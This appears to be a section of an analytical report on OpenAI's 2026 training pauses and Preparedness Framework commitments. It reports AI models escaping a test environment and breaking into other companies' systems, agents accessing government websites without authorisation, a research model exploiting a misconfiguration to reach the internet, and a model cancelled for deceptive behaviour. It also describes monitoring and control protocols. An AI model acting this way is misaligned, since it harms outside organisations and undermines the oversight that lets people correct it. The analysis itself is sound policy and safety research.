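OpenAI may have had a chance to use the provision in August 2026. In Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, the head of a security company argues that freely downloadable models already had similar hacking abilities, so OpenAI's limits would mainly inconvenience honest customers. If OpenAI had confirmed this, it could have begun to argue for lowering its safeguards, but it raised them instead.

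### What stopped and what continued in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused much of its research while it repaired its defences. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the incident. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

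Two later OpenAI posts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), give most of the details of the first pause in the table below. The dates of the second pause come from news reports.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with code execution or internet tools | Stopped immediately after the July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
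| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks | By 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Put on hold | 28 August |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security rules | Paused from 7 August | As each project met the rules |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Mostly continued, under stricter controls | – |
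| Training of the latest models (second pause) | Paused in late September | 1 October |

OpenAI kept selling its existing models, so the pauses affected its research and future products more than its current revenue. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors, such as running a model during training.

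That resembles the 2023 pledge in size, but the compute is allocated very differently. Superalignment had to ask managers for chips that other teams also wanted. Monitoring compute is attached to each training run, so it grows with the company's research, and a manager who wants the run has to provide it. Theories of business strengths suggest that this arrangement should last longer, provided OpenAI keeps the rule that no run may go ahead without monitoring.

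OpenAI also made part of its promise a routine procedure. Before July it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Now small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule makes stopping the default, and staff can practise it on small incidents before a large one.

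The large run restarted once OpenAI decided that its new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got the model on 3 September, with ordinary paying customers to follow within days. The limited release came 27 days after OpenAI first announced its concerns. OpenAI had not previously set a public release date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were a delay.

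The company supported its decision with test results. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used jailbreaks to get prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model on sale. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI's other defences must still catch about one jailbreak in twelve. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

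OpenAI had been too confident about its own security. According to a news flash by the Chinese financial service 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*), the company later disclosed that on 2 September an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access. If the date is right, that was five days after the large run restarted.

OpenAI halted training again later that month. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. 华尔街见闻 instead links the pause to the model that reached the internet, and both may have contributed. OpenAI told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.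 Training resumed on 1 October, within about a week. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had by then barred internet access during frontier training.

### Whether OpenAI kept its stopping commitment

The Preparedness Framework says OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls it had set out on the day it announced its concerns.

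This is consistent with the framework's text, which requires OpenAI to *specify* safeguards before it continues. A company can do that in a document overnight. A separate passage requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, which is why pausing the unprotected work mattered. OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra was Critical. It had been less cautious in February with GPT-5.3-Codex.

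So OpenAI kept the commitment and gave something up to do so. But the company did less than a reader would have expected if they took "halt further development" to mean stopping all work on the model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet safety standards, according to a New York Times report relayed in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). This second-hand account deserves less weight than OpenAI's own posts about its August pause. To judge how demanding the decision was, outsiders would need to know which test the model failed and how close it came to passing.

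If the report is accurate, OpenAI would have kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode, to let deception block a launch, by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. It would also have given up more than it did with the August pause, since it eventually sold the first Astra.

OpenAI's commercial loss from cancelling the model was probably moderate. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a new model, and OpenAI gave up an upgrade to it. The company was also explaining to several governments what its agents had done on their websites. A deceptive new model could have caused another scandal within days, so a manager who cared only about revenue might have cancelled it too.

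### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had several simultaneous reasons to stop. Two of them were a recent incident and a capability threshold, and comparing its 2026 pauses with other decisions helps to separate these two.

| Case | Recent incident | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, June 2025 | No | Approaching High | Stronger safeguards and more testing |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No | Treated as High | Release, with disputed safeguards |
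| OpenAI, July 2026 | Yes | None newly reached | Two-week training pause |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Possibly Critical | Unprotected work paused; largest run on hold |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Yes | None cited | Training pause of several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | Critical already reached | Second training pause |

All the training pauses in the table followed an incident. The two-week pause in particular seems to have had little to do with the framework. Condon dates it to July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, and Seetharaman writes for Reuters that the incident prompted it. OpenAI disputes part of this. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company stressed that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach but part of a wider tightening of standards as models improve.

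Anthropic is the most useful comparison, because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic still said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. OpenAI, which had a commitment to stop, and Anthropic, which no longer had one, therefore did much the same thing after similar events. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the promises, although two labs are a very small sample.

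The framework did have some effect of its own. OpenAI responded to the finding on 7 August by extending its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools and applying its strictest security rules to Astra. It might have taken these steps anyway, but the framework gave staff an agreed threshold to point to, so they did not have to persuade managers from scratch that Astra was dangerous.

OpenAI was also protecting itself. A model that can break out of a test environment could damage the company's own network or expose its model weights, so even a lab that cared only about its next model would want to secure its research systems. Many of the new measures, such as isolating networks and encrypting weights more strongly, are standard security practice. But OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first, when it could have started with product work, which is some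 evidence that self-interest was not its only motive.

Pressure from governments is harder to assess. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so the government does not seem to have ordered the first pause. In September President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its framework. Around the second pause, OpenAI also apologised to Australia, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and its own poor handling of the response.

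The competitive situation probably made the pauses easier to bear than the simplest race model implies. Anthropic lost several weeks of training in the same summer, though OpenAI may not have known this when it stopped. OpenAI also had a much stronger model nearly ready, so it was unlikely to lose many customers over a short delay. It could also hope to make rivals pay for the same precautions. In its policy newsletter, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training, which it had just started doing more thoroughly itself. Hart's argument about environmental rules predicts this strategy, and the amendment could still benefit the public.

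The explanations lead to different predictions about future cases. If the framework has an effect on its own, OpenAI will stop when a model reaches a Critical threshold, even with no recent scandal. If the company mainly protects its own systems, it will be slower to stop for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since that danger lies almost entirely outside its network. If the decision depends mainly on OpenAI's competitive position, pauses will become shorter or disappear when a rival has just launched a better model. Dated advice from the Safety Advisory Group would help distinguish these explanations sooner, because it would show what staff recommended before the news became public and whether leaders overruled them.

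OpenAI's revision of its framework will be another test of theories of business strengths. In August the company said that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. A month later it went further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use, an aspiration for now. If the new framework makes the documentation compulsory and keeps the duty to halt, it will contradict what the theories predict. If it replaces that duty with guidelines, OpenAI will have done what they predict, after the commitment had applied once.

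### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had violated company protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as safety staff involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident.

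According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the researchers alleged in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts that the company's reasons for firing them were pretexts and that it had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni had worked with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models monitorable. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

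OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan notes that OpenAI didn't give more specifics.

The researchers feared that OpenAI might retreat from its promises to let outside monitors work inside the company and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI's new safeguards depend heavily on the second promise, because its monitors read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. If a new training method made models more capable but their reasoning unreadable, the company would have a commercial reason to use the method, but its monitors would miss more. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment.

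Both accounts could be largely true. Companies need rules on confidential information, and an outside investigation of a security breach involves a lot of it. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need to know the wording of the rule, what the researchers shared, and how the company treated staff who broke the same rule for reasons unrelated to safety.

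### What insiders can and cannot establish

Leike's statement is good evidence that Superalignment was short of compute. He led the team that asked for chips, so he was well placed to know whether it got them. Several other people told Fortune much the same, and OpenAI could have refuted them by publishing one number. His statement is weaker evidence about how much the company spent on safety as a whole, which one team's leader might not know.

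Insiders know less about motives. The three researchers can report what managers told them, and Korbak's account of his dismissal is useful because it partly agrees with OpenAI's. Both sides say the dispute concerned information, and Korbak adds that METR received it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He may be right, but he is inferring the motive for a decision that other people made and that he could not observe.

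An earlier dismissal raised the same difficulty. OpenAI fired the Superalignment researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He later said he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo about what he saw as weak security. In *OpenAI #8*, the commentator Mowshowitz thought the story looked bad for the company if it was true and complete, but warned that readers had heard only one side. Employers often decline to discuss individual dismissals, for both legal and self-serving reasons, so their silence does not confirm the employee's version.

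People who complain in public are also an unusual sample. If a well-run lab has 200 safety staff and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaving with a public grievance in a given year, three or more will do so in about three years out of four. The number of critics alone is therefore weak evidence about a lab's culture, and specific claims that others can check are stronger evidence.

Public criticism can also understate a problem. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been mistaken about the facts.

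In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to protect people who raise concerns about risk. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter was mostly about the right to speak and described little specific misconduct. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* placed the letter in a pattern familiar from Meta and Google, in which a company gives a safety team priority for a while, executives lose interest, and the team gradually loses funding. Some of its members then speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. A few weeks later, Kwon's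 letter about the 20 percent pledge came close to that last step.

The dismissals of 2026 could affect how much outsiders learn in future. The three researchers wrote that the company's communications about their case had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, a lack of open disagreement will be weaker evidence that OpenAI has no safety problems. Some evidence suggests that outsiders can still report bad news. 华尔街见闻 reports that in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. METR made this public even though OpenAI had recently dismissed an employee who says he lost his job over how he talked to the evaluator.
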